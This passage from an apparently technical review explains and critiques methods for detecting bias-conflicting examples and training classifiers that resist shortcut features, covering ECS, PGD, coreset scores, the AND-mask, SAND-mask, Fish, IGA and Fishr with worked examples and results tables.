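Training only on confident examples keeps out most conflicting images, since a model that follows the shortcut gives their labels a low probability. The model still memorises a few and classifies them confidently, and further training reinforces the memorisation. The second model is used to catch these images, because two networks with different starting points tend to memorise different ones. An image that only one network classifies confidently may well be a memorised conflicting image. The gradient ascent step makes that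 network forget the image by updating its parameters to increase the loss.

After each epoch, ECS computes 1 − p for every training example and averages it over the two models. The final score is the average over all epochs. An image that the models memorise late in training still gets a fairly high score because the early epochs count too. Averaging also removes the need to choose the best epoch.

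The right η depends on the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5 for Colored MNIST, 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR10 and 0.9 for the two-class datasets. If η is too low, the auxiliary models train on conflicting images and recall drops. If it is too high, the models never learn the harder aligned images, which are then mistaken for conflicting ones, and precision drops.

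The table shows average precision as Zhao and colleagues added the components, along with the two older remedies.

| Scoring method | Colored MNIST, 2% | CelebA, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27.0 | 13.3 |
| Early stopping, as in Just Train Twice | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 37.0 | 27.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, averaged over epochs | 89.3 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary network, averaged over epochs | 53.8 | 46.5 |
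| Averaging and confident picking | 95.0 | 61.5 |
| Averaging, confident picking and second model (ECS) | 98.8 | 67.6 |

Averaging over epochs accounts for much of the improvement. It raises the score of generalised cross-entropy from 37.0% to 89.3% on Colored MNIST and adds almost no overhead. The second model adds 3.8 points on Colored MNIST and 6.1 on CelebA, but requires training another network. Using four models instead of two raised the Colored MNIST score only from 98.8% to 99.0%.

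GA needs two groups, so ECS labels an example as conflicting if its score is at least 0.8 and as aligned otherwise. Zhao and colleagues used this threshold on every dataset.

| Dataset | Conflict share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 99.5 | 70.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 99.6 | 92.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first version | 5% | 96.3 | 92.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first version | 0.5% | 76.0 | 94.8 |
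| Corrupted CIFAR10, second version | 5% | 99.2 | 94.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, second version | 0.5% | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| CelebA | 1% | 79.1 | 50.0 |

On Colored MNIST, recall is higher when conflicting images are rarer, probably because the auxiliary models then become more biased. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR10, precision falls as conflicting images become rarer. Going by the percentages, about 90 images are wrongly flagged when the conflicting share is 5%, and about 75 when it is 0.5%. The number of truly conflicting images drops far more, from 2,500 to 250, so difficult aligned images make up a much larger part of the flagged group.

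ECS does clearly worse on the two photographic datasets, where it misses a third to a half of the conflicting images. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### What poor detection does to GA

To see how much detection matters, Zhao and colleagues ran GA with the groups from each scoring method. They compared them at similar precision (91% to 100% on Colored MNIST and 78% to 80% on CelebA), so the methods differed mainly in recall.

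| Scoring method | Colored MNIST: recall | Colored MNIST: GA accuracy | CelebA: recall | CelebA: GA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.8 | 49.2 | 1.5 | 78.9 |
| Early stopping | 2.2 | 58.9 | 20.6 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary network, averaged | 5.5 | 62.7 | 16.2 | 82.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 23.4 | 76.6 | 16.9 | 84.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, averaged | 45.7 | 86.3 | 27.3 | 86.2 |
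| Averaging and confident picking | 67.9 | 88.9 | 39.6 | 87.9 |
| ECS | 84.8 | 89.5 | 50.0 | 89.1 |
| No GA (ordinary training) | – | 73.6 | – | 77.4 |

When the scoring method's recall is 0.8% on Colored MNIST, GA is 24 points worse than ordinary training. The method finds about ten of the dataset's roughly 1,200 conflicting images and wrongly flags one other image. GA then shrinks the total contribution of all unflagged images, including the 1,190 missed ones, to match that of the eleven flagged images. At the first step, when all residuals are equal, each missed image has about 1/8,700 of the weight of a flagged one (with γ at 1.6). About 95% of random batches of 256 also contain no flagged image and so produce no gradient.

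The network is in effect learning from ten conflicting images. Its 49.2% is in line with the 53.9% that GA reached with true labels when the dataset had only 30 conflicting images. Ordinary training, by contrast, gives all 1,200 images full weight.

Recall matters less once the method has found a varied enough set of examples. On Colored MNIST, raising recall from 67.9% to 84.8% improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, and GA with ECS did as well as GA with true labels. On CelebA, GA was still improving at a recall of 50%, and true labels would add about three points. Very low recall did no harm on CelebA, perhaps because the network starts from pretrained features and can learn more from a few images.

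False alarms do a different kind of damage. Suppose GA with γ = 1 balances the two groups of coloured digits perfectly, but only a fraction P of the flagged images really conflict. Ignoring the missed images, the first push on the shortcut weight relative to the core weight is then

shortcut push ÷ core push = 2 × (1 − P)

This is zero at perfect precision, 0.44 at 78% precision (about what ECS has on Waterbirds), and 1.8 under ordinary training. If precision fell below one half, the shortcut would lead again, though by less than under ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues also put precision first when they chose the 0.8 threshold. They reasoned that GA needs a mostly correct conflicting group to work at all, and that recall then adds variety.

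### Sampling in proportion to gradient norm

Per-sample Gradient-norm Debiasing (PGD), which Ahn and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids the threshold by never sorting the examples into groups. It has three steps:

1. Train a biased model with generalised cross-entropy, using α = 0.7.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss for each training example under that model. The example's sampling probability is the norm (length) of its gradient divided by the sum of all the norms.
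3. Continue training from the biased model's parameters with ordinary cross-entropy, drawing batches according to these probabilities. Random crops, rotations and colour changes add some variety to images that come up repeatedly.

Computing a full gradient for every example would be expensive, so Ahn and colleagues use only the gradient on the last layer's parameters. This gradient has a simple form. The last layer multiplies a vector of features h by a weight matrix to get the logits. Let e be the error vector, which is another name for the gradient on the logits. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weight connecting feature j to class c is e_c × h_j. Summing the squares over all pairs gives

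Σ (e_c × h_j)² = (Σ e_c²) × (Σ h_j²)

and taking the square root gives

gradient norm = norm of e × norm of h

If the layer also has a bias term for each class, the second factor becomes √(‖h‖² + 1). In the earlier three-class example, with derivatives of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the norm of e is 0.37. With two classes, the norm of e is always √2 times the residual.

PGD's score is therefore close to the one behind ECS, multiplied by the size of the example's features. Ahn and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that gradients contain much more information than a model's outputs. That is true of the whole gradient, but the norm of the last-layer gradient adds only the size of the features to the information in the error vector.

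This sampling favours the conflicting group more when the auxiliary model is more biased. With residuals of 0.09 on the 95 aligned digits and 0.79 on the 5 conflicting ones, and features of equal size, conflicting images would make up 32% of the draws. With residuals of 0.02 and 0.95, they would make up 71%. GA sets the balance between the groups directly, whereas in PGD it depends on the auxiliary model.

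### The theory behind PGD

Ahn and colleagues justify the sampling rule with Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. It is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the label. Their first theorem states that, for a large number n of training examples and with high probability,

expected test loss ≤ (1 ÷ 2n) × Tr[I_train(θ̂)⁻¹] × Tr[I_test(θ*)]

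Here Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), I_train and I_test are the Fisher information on the training and test distributions, and θ̂ and θ* are the parameters of the trained model and a perfect model. Only the first trace depends on the training data, so Ahn and colleagues propose choosing the sampling probabilities that minimize it.

This theorem's assumptions conflict. One requires the perfect model to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1. The log-probability is then at its maximum, so its gradient is zero, which the proof also uses. This makes the Fisher information at θ* zero, but another assumption requires it to be invertible at every parameter value, including θ*. The theorem also relies on the trained parameters approaching the perfect ones as the data grow, and a network that has settled on a shortcut is far from them. The bound may be a useful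 motivation for PGD, but it provides no guarantees about the method.

The second theorem concerns a model with a single parameter θ, in which every majority example has the loss ½(θ + a)² and every minority example has the loss ½(θ − a)². The trace is smallest when each example's sampling probability is proportional to its gradient norm at the value of θ that ordinary training reaches.

With 95 majority examples, 5 minority examples and a = 1, ordinary training ends at θ = −0.9, where the gradients cancel. Each majority example has a gradient of 0.1 there and each minority example has a gradient of −1.9, so the rule draws each minority example 19 times as often as each majority example. The two groups then have equal total probability, because 95 × 0.1 and 5 × 1.9 are both 9.5, and training with these probabilities ends at θ = 0. In this setting, the rule needs no group labels to achieve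 the same balance as ordinary resampling.

The toy model leaves out what makes shortcuts a problem, which is that a better solution exists. Shape classifies both groups of coloured digits correctly, but the toy model's two groups have opposite optimal values for its only parameter, so it can only compromise. The result also depends on the gradients cancelling at the end of ordinary training, but PGD takes its gradients from a model trained with generalised cross-entropy, where cross-entropy gradients need not cancel. In a network that has memorised everything, all the gradients are close to zero and their ratios carry little information about the groups. Ahn and colleagues found that PGD lowers the trace in real networks on Colored MNIST, which is consistent with the theory but does not establish that the lower trace causes the higher accuracy.

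### How well PGD works

Ahn and colleagues ran each method three times on Colored MNIST, with the same convolutional network and data augmentation for all of them. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

| Conflict share | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Feature augmentation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60.9 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| 1% | 79.1 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
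| 5% | 95.1 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 |

The result for the 1% share is uncertain because the paper also gives it as 97.35% in several ablations. PGD's lead over Learning from Failure at that share is therefore between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. In a further comparison over 25 runs, PGD's advantage over feature augmentation was statistically significant at shares of 0.5% (p = 0.016) and 1% (p = 0.012), but not at 5% (p = 0.29).

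On Corrupted CIFAR10, PGD beat feature augmentation by 5.7 points (42.0% against 36.4%) when 1% of the training examples were bias-conflicting, but by only 0.2 points when 0.5% were. On bFFHQ, its unbiased accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 82.8% for feature augmentation and 77.8% for ordinary training.

The other main tests used CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims correlate with the label. For both datasets, Ahn and colleagues took the other methods' results from an earlier paper. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

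| Method | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.9 / 47.7 | 92.1 / 58.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 85.1 / 77.2 | 92.5 / 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1 / 81.5 | 91.1 / 69.3 |
| PGD | 88.6 / 88.8 | 92.1 / 70.6 |

PGD's reported average accuracy on CelebA is lower than its worst-group accuracy, which is impossible if both figures describe the same model. The results of a second CelebA experiment, with a smaller network, are more plausible. There, PGD's average accuracy was 89.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 82.7%, about level with the best competing method's 82.5%. On CivilComments, PGD improved worst-group accuracy by 12 points over ordinary training without lowering the average, but it beat Just Train Twice by only 1.3 points.

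The ablation on Colored MNIST with a 0.5% share shows how much of the result comes from the sampling rule.

| Generalised cross-entropy | Data augmentation | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 84.9 |
| no | yes | 91.2 |
| yes | no | 93.2 |
| yes | yes | 96.9 |

Sampling by gradient norm, without generalised cross-entropy or augmentation, beats ordinary training with augmentation by 24 points. Adding generalised cross-entropy helps more than adding augmentation, which fits the idea that the auxiliary model has to be strongly biased. At the same share, Ahn and colleagues also found that raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the auxiliary model's unbiased accuracy from 19.9% to 18.1% and raised the final model's from 89.9% to 96.9%.

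Replacing the gradient norm with the loss lowered accuracy to 30.6%, far below ordinary training. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm separates the groups better. Another possible reason is that the loss has no upper limit, so a few images with a tiny p can account for many of the draws, while the error vector's norm never exceeds √2. Squaring the gradient norm, which also exaggerates the differences between examples, lowered accuracy too. A comparison with the plain residual would better test whether the gradient contributes anything, since the residual has an upper limit and differs from the gradient norm only in lacking the feature norm.

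PGD computes its scores once, from the final biased model, which seems at odds with Zhao and colleagues' finding that generalised cross-entropy had poor average precision without averaging over epochs. The likely explanation is that Ahn and colleagues' networks memorise less. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, as well as a penalty on large weights and usually data augmentation, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained a plain fully connected network on unaugmented digits. Updating the scores at every epoch lowered PGD's accuracy from 96.9% to 92.2% and increased training time from 34 minutes to nearly three hours. Ordinary training took 15 minutes.

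If the data contain no shortcut, both detection methods emphasise examples that are merely hard. This lowered accuracy only slightly on randomly coloured digits. GA with ECS reached 96.8%, against 97.8% for ordinary training, and PGD reached 98.4%, against 99.0%.

### Difficulty scores on other datasets

Most of the evidence so far comes from a handful of datasets, several of them artificial. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five scores on ten datasets of images and text in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. They were studying coresets, small subsets of the training data meant to replace the full set. One of the scores, EL2N, is the norm of the error vector, or PGD's last-layer gradient norm without the feature-norm factor.

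EL2N and a score based on prediction uncertainty ranked bias-conflicting examples well above chance on all five datasets studied most closely. A score that counts how often a network learns and then forgets an example was less dependable. Its average precision was 23.9% on Waterbirds, where chance is 4.7%, but 35.9% on MetaShift, where chance is 30.4%. (MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.) Scores based on distances between pretrained features did little better than chance on the more realistic datasets. On CivilComments, one such score reached 37.3%, slightly below chance at 38.2%.

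Finding conflicting examples did not always lead to a better model. The next table gives worst-group accuracy after training on a 40% subset of the data. The last column shows the results when true group labels are used to balance the subset as far as possible. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words act as the shortcut.

| Dataset | Random subset | Highest EL2N scores | Balanced with group labels |
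|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.0 | 87.2 | 84.4 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 83.3 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 72.0 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 71.1 |

The highest-scoring examples beat a random subset on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and lost on three. On CelebA, the lowest-scoring examples did best, with 79.0%.

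Smaller subsets of high-scoring examples did worse, even though they were less biased. Dharmasiri and colleagues then took the same number of examples from each group and varied only which ones. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, taking the hardest examples from each group gave results similar to or worse than taking random ones. The highest scores often belong to outliers or mislabelled images, and leaving out the top 3% helped in some of the smallest subsets.

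These results only partly carry over to GA and PGD, which keep the whole training set and change how much each example counts. They therefore retain variety that is lost when the easy examples are discarded. Still, the experiments show that high average precision is not enough, because a method that emphasises the highest-scoring examples may be emphasising the least useful members of the conflicting group.

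Fazla and Hashemi trace this problem to using a single score. If the shortcut dominates the loss, a common bird on an unusual background scores higher than a strange bird on a common one, and the score is a poor measure of how hard the bird itself is. They therefore compute two scores. The first is the average loss of a biased model, which they train by giving more weight to low-loss examples after each epoch. They get the second by freezing that model and combining it with a new network during training, as in product-of-experts. The new network then has to learn the core feature, and its average loss measures how hard that feature is.

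Their method first selects examples with a high shortcut score, then fills the rest of the subset from the remaining examples by core score. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 10% of the data, averaged over three runs. In this version of UrbanCars, the background is the only shortcut.

| Selection | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
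| Highest EL2N scores | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Two separate scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Balanced with group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| All data, classes balanced | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |

EL2N again does well on some datasets and badly on others. The two-score method matches or beats balancing with true labels on all but Waterbirds, where it is less than a point behind. To check that the second score measures the core feature, Fazla and Hashemi compared it with scores from a network trained on birds without backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means they are proportional. This check was possible only because the birds in Waterbirds can be isolated from their backgrounds, so it is less certain that the scores separate as cleanly on other datasets.

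### A signal after memorisation

All of these methods try to find the conflicting examples before the network memorises them, or to prevent memorisation. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes waiting until training has finished, on the grounds that a prediction based on memorised details should be more fragile than one based on a rule shared by many examples. Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image and flagged those for which a fully trained network changed its prediction. This takes two forward passes per image and needs no stopping epoch or score threshold.

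The network changed its prediction on about 70% of the conflicting images, but on 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because aligned images far outnumber conflicting ones, 293 of the 462 images flagged this way were false alarms, for a precision of 36.6%. Retraining with flagged and unflagged images sampled equally within each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

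Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision here, because giving extra weight to an aligned image does less harm than neglecting a conflicting one. Zhao and colleagues' recall results support the second half of that argument. However, the two-feature model suggests that false alarms still do some harm. At a precision of 36.6%, balancing the groups would reduce but not remove the first push towards the shortcut, taking it from 1.8 to about 1.3 relative to the core feature.

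The experiment covers one dataset with one random seed and one blur strength, so it is preliminary evidence at best. The result also has a possible explanation that doesn't involve memorisation. Kumar's blur removes fine detail but preserves coarse structure and colour, so on Waterbirds it removes much of the bird and keeps the background. A network that uses both would then predict the class that the background suggests, which changes its prediction only when bird and background disagree. If so, the method depends on the shortcut surviving the blur, and it could fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a small marker on an X-ray.

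## Favouring updates on which groups agree: gradient masks and gradient matching

The methods so far change how much each example counts. Direction-based methods instead favour parameter changes that help in every environment. The hope is that a shortcut will weaken or fail in some environments, while the features that define the class work everywhere.

### The AND-mask

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* that averaging gradients acts like a logical OR. A pattern that lowers the loss in only one environment still contributes to the average, so the network can learn a patchwork of rules that each work in only some environments. They compare this to studying two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows printed over the solutions and one with handwritten answers. A reader can solve every puzzle by looking for arrows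 or handwriting, but has to learn chess if limited to methods that work in both books.

A logical AND would keep a change only if every environment supports it. The geometric mean of the gradients behaves roughly like this, because it is close to zero whenever one of its factors is. But it exists only when all the signs match, and a single zero blocks the update entirely. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each component, which discards most of the information in the size of the mean. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary average and use only the signs to decide which parameters to update. With d environments, the AND-mask updates a parameter if

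|sum of the d gradient signs| ≥ τ × d

and otherwise sets its gradient to zero. The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the mask lets everything through, and at τ = 1 all environments must agree. With ten environments and τ = 0.6, at least eight must share a sign.

If the gradient signs are random, a parameter passes a mask with τ = 1 with probability 2/2^d, where d is the number of environments. This is 50% for two environments and 0.2% for ten. Parascandolo and colleagues proved that, with any threshold above zero, the expected squared length of a purely random gradient shrinks exponentially with d, rather than in proportion to 1/d as it does under plain averaging.

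### Experiments with the AND-mask

The main test is a synthetic two-class problem. Two of the 34 inputs place each example on one of two interlocking spirals. The spiral determines the class in every environment, but separating the two spirals requires a very curved decision boundary. The other 32 inputs contain the shortcut, a random vector specific to each environment, with its sign reversed in one of the two classes. A single straight boundary can separate the classes in all 32 training environments, so the shortcut is much easier to learn than the spirals. In the test data, the shortcut inputs are random.

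The AND-mask, with τ = 1, was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. Dropout, weight penalties, batch normalisation and a method that trains the network's features not to reveal the environment all stayed near chance. Ordinary training learned the spirals only when given 1,024 environments. The test suits the mask very well, because the random vectors push any given shortcut weight up in about half of the environments and down in the rest.

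The other experiments concern memorisation. Parascandolo and colleagues trained a network on the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with entirely random labels, treating each of the 80 images in a batch as its own environment. Without the mask, the network memorised the labels. Raising the threshold slightly prevented this, and the masked network still learned and generalised when given the true labels. When they shuffled only 25% of the labels, the unmasked network's test accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the masked network's rose slowly throughout. A threshold of 0.2 worked best in this second experiment.

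Parascandolo and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an expert player of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. They used 64 levels for training and 2,000 new ones for testing. Each batch came from a single level, and the mask compared gradient signs across successive batches. After 1,024 tuning trials for each method, the ten best masked runs had a lower test loss than the ten best unmasked ones. This is useful evidence from a less artificial task, but the experiment does not isolate a known shortcut. The researchers consider the AND-mask unlikely to be practical for every application.

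### When the mask removes colour and when it keeps it

In the two-feature model of coloured digits, the mask works perfectly if the environments are the aligned and conflicting groups. The two groups always push the colour weight in opposite directions, so with τ = 1 it stays at zero throughout training. A weight that responds to a pen mark on a single image gets a gradient from only one group, so the mask blocks its updates too.

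Someone who can form those two environments already knows which examples conflict, though. Suppose the environments are instead two collections in which 90% and 80% of the digits are aligned. The average first pushes on the colour weight are

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

Both are positive, so the mask keeps them. Both environments also push the core weight by 0.5, so the masked update is the same as in ordinary training and favours colour.

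The gradient signs for colour eventually disagree across environments, but that may be too late for the mask to prevent reliance on colour. In the two-class Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. A logistic classifier trained on one environment gives each feature a contribution equal to the log-odds that it is right. For colour, this is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. The gradients from both environments increase the colour weight until its contribution reaches about 1.39, so the mask starts to block it only around that point. Colour would then still outweigh shape whenever the two disagree, because the best contribution for shape is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

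Parascandolo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which 80% of cow photographs in one environment and 90% in another show grass. They argue that a single collection should be enough if every photograph counts as its own environment, because grass is missing from 20% of the cow pictures while the cow is always there. In the two-feature model, the agreement among single examples on the colour weight is

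aligned fraction − conflict share

or 0.6 when 80% are aligned. A threshold between 0.6 and 1 would block colour and keep shape.

This becomes harder as conflicting examples become rarer. The threshold has to be above 0.9 when 5% of examples conflict, and above 0.99 when 0.5% do. At 0.5%, about two thirds of random batches of 80 contain no conflicting image, so every image in them agrees on colour. The thresholds that worked in the experiments on photographs and games were far lower, between 0.2 and 0.5.

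A more basic problem is that wrong labels can make examples agree less on the intended feature than on the biased one. In the two-class Colored MNIST, with the two training environments pooled, shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%. Agreement among single examples is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on shape and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on colour, so any threshold that blocks colour also blocks shape. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled cow pictures could lead the method to discard the features of cows.

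### Dead zones and the SAND-mask

A strict mask can also block updates the network needs. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, point out that at τ = 1 only two of the 2^d possible sign patterns across d environments pass, all positive and all negative. If the signs were random, the mask would block a parameter's update 75% of the time with three environments and more than 99.9% of the time with sixteen. They call the regions of parameter space where the mask removes the gradient "dead zones".

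An optimiser can leave a dead zone if it uses momentum, which keeps moving a parameter in the direction of earlier gradients. Shahtalebi and colleagues tested this on the spirals and found that the AND-mask's accuracy depended heavily on the momentum setting. Accuracy also fell when they added noise to the spiral inputs, because noise can easily flip the sign of a tiny gradient, which counts as much as a large one in the vote. Some random starting points gave much worse results than others.

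Their remedy, the smoothed AND-mask or SAND-mask, multiplies each gradient component by a number between 0 and 1:

max(0, tanh[(A − τ) ÷ σ²])

Here A is the absolute value of the average sign, and σ² is the variance of the environments' gradients divided by the square of their mean. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. A parameter gets a full update if the environments agree on both the sign and the size of the change, and a smaller one if they agree only on the sign. A lower τ then shrinks the dead zones without letting through every majority vote at full strength. (At τ = 1 the formula would block everything, because A is never more than 1.)

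Comparing gradient sizes could in principle expose a shortcut that is stronger in one environment than in another. In the 90% and 80% example, however, 0.8 and 0.6 are too similar for this to work. With τ = 0.9, the multiplier for the colour weight is above 0.98 at the first step, so it barely reduces that weight's update.

On the spirals, the SAND-mask did worse than the method it was meant to improve. The table gives each method's test accuracy when Shahtalebi and colleagues tuned it on held-out data from the training environments and when they tuned it on held-out data from the test environment.

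| Method | Tuned on training environments | Tuned on test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8 | 94.2 |
| Invariant Risk Minimization | 54.7 | 89.0 |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.3 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 |

Even ordinary training does well when tuned on the test environment, so the left column is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar data. In that column, the AND-mask reaches an impressive 88.0%, while the SAND-mask is close to chance.

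Neither mask changes the loss function. Shahtalebi and colleagues note that training therefore doesn't stop once the network has learned the shared features. As long as some training loss remains, the gradients can keep moving the network towards a worse solution.

### Rewarding gradients that point the same way

Gradient matching builds agreement into the objective. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, add a reward for the inner product of the environments' gradients. For two environments with average gradients G₁ and G₂, their objective is to minimise

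average loss − γ × (G₁ · G₂)

where γ sets the strength of the reward. With more environments, the inner product is averaged over all pairs. They call this inter-domain gradient matching, "domain" being another word for environment.

The inner product of two environments' gradients, G₁ · G₂, measures how much a step for one environment helps the other. If a small step of size α follows the first environment's gradient downhill, the loss in the second changes by about −α(G₁ · G₂). The step helps both environments if the inner product is positive, and helps the first at the expense of the second if it is negative.

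Optimising this objective directly is expensive. The gradient of G₁ · G₂ is H₁G₂ + H₂G₁, where H₁ and H₂ are the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. Shi and colleagues therefore propose Fish, an algorithm that needs only ordinary gradients. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the current parameters θ.
2. Put the environments, or a sample of them, in random order.
3. Take one ordinary gradient step on the copy for each environment in turn, using a batch from that environment alone.
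4. Move the original parameters a fraction ε of the way towards the copy.

The reward for alignment comes from the order of the steps. With two environments, let g₁ and g₂ be the batch gradients at θ and α the step size. The first step moves the copy by −αg₁. At the new position, the second environment's gradient is approximately

g₂ − αH₂g₁

by a first-order Taylor expansion. After both steps the copy has moved by

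−α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁

When the environments come in the opposite order, the last term is α²H₁g₂. Both orders are equally likely, and the average of H₂g₁ and H₁g₂ is half the gradient of g₁ · g₂. The expected movement is therefore

−α(g₁ + g₂) + (α²/2) × gradient of (g₁ · g₂)

The first term is ordinary training, and the second increases the inner product. Shi and colleagues subtracted the ordinary training term and proved that, as α approaches zero, the direction of the remainder approaches that of the inner product's gradient.

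The theorem concerns direction and doesn't establish how strong the effect is. Comparing the expected movement with a step on the full objective gives γ = α/4 for two environments, so the small step sizes typical of deep networks make the reward very weak. At α = 0.0001, which Shi and colleagues used for one satellite-image dataset, γ would be 0.000025. They also tested a version of Fish with an adjustable γ and found that changing it made little difference. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, but they used Adam on most of their larger datasets.

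Ordinary training also updates on one batch after another, so the same expansion applies to it, but its batches mix the environments. With ε = 1, Fish is ordinary training on batches that each come from one environment.

### Where gradient matching finds the right feature

Shi and colleagues illustrate the objective with four yes-or-no features and two training environments. In each environment, half the examples have none of the features and label 0. Another 40% have the first feature, one other feature that differs between environments, and label 1. The last 10% have only the first feature, and 70% of these have label 0.

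Predicting the label from the first feature alone gives 50% + 40% + 3% = 93% accuracy in every environment. A classifier that relies on the two environment-specific features gets 50% + 40% + 7% = 97% in training. Neither of these features appears in the test environment, so the classifier gets the whole 40% wrong and scores 57%.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weight on the shared feature | Weight on each training-only feature |
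|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 57% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Fish | 93% | 93% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If a feature never appears in an environment, its weight has zero gradient there, so it adds nothing to the inner product. The shared feature gets a gradient in both environments.

A larger test uses images of squares and ovals. Each training environment has its own pair of colours, one for each shape, but in the test set colour does not predict shape. With 10 or more environments, Fish exceeded 90% accuracy on the test images. Ordinary training stayed near 50% with up to 20 environments and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Fish did about as well as optimising the objective directly and was ten times faster. To check that the grouping matters, Shi and colleagues ran Fish on randomly mixed batches, and accuracy with 10 environments fell from 100% to 50%.

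As with the spirals, the shortcuts in these tests differ in kind between environments. They are easier to detect than one shortcut whose strength varies. For the 90% and 80% collections of digits, the average first pushes on the core and colour weights are (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.6), and their inner product is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.73

Colour accounts for 0.48 of this, almost twice as much as shape. The two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they are almost perfectly aligned even though colour dominates both.

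The inner product also depends on the gradients' lengths. It is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so doubling both lengths quadruples it even if the directions stay the same. Gradients tend to be longer where the loss is higher, so the objective can reward a model for fitting the data badly. When Shi and colleagues optimised the objective directly, they divided by the lengths to prevent the gradients from exploding. Fish doesn't include this correction, but both approaches arrived at the same weights in the four-feature example.

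### Matching the variance of gradients

Inter-environment Gradient Alignment (IGA), which *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) introduced, penalises differences between the environments' gradients. It adds to the average loss a penalty proportional to the variance of each gradient component across environments, summed over all components. For two environments this variance is

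¼ × ‖G₁ − G₂‖² = ¼ × (‖G₁‖² + ‖G₂‖² − 2G₁ · G₂)

The penalty therefore rewards the inner product, as Fish does, but also discourages long gradients.

Shi and colleagues object that IGA cannot correct a model that already fits every training environment perfectly. All the gradients are then zero, and so is their variance, even if the model relies on shortcuts. Shi and colleagues' own objective depends on the length of the gradients, so it can favour a solution that fits less well if its gradients are aligned. This could reward a bad fit, but it also helps the method avoid overfitting.

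*Fishr* (2021) measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each environment and penalises differences in that variance between environments. To save computation, it compares the variance of each gradient component separately and uses only the gradients of the final classifier.

Both variance methods can detect a shortcut that differs only in strength. The table shows the quantities each method compares at the first step, for the 90% and 80% environments.

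| Quantity | Core weight | Colour weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average push, 90% aligned | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average push, 80% aligned | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| AND-mask | update allowed | update allowed |
| Contribution to the inner product (Fish) | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Variance of the average push across environments (IGA) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Variance of single-example pushes in each environment (Fishr) | 0 and 0 | 0.36 and 0.64 |

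Only the last two rows single out colour. The IGA penalty is small, so it needs a large multiplier to have any effect. The Fishr penalty is larger because each image pushes the colour weight by exactly +1 or −1, and the mix differs considerably between the two environments.

Matching gradients has some theoretical basis. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, considered environments in which the features that define the class have the same distribution and only the other features vary. They proved that if a model's predictions depend only on the defining features, and would still do so after any small change to its parameters, its gradients are the same in every environment.

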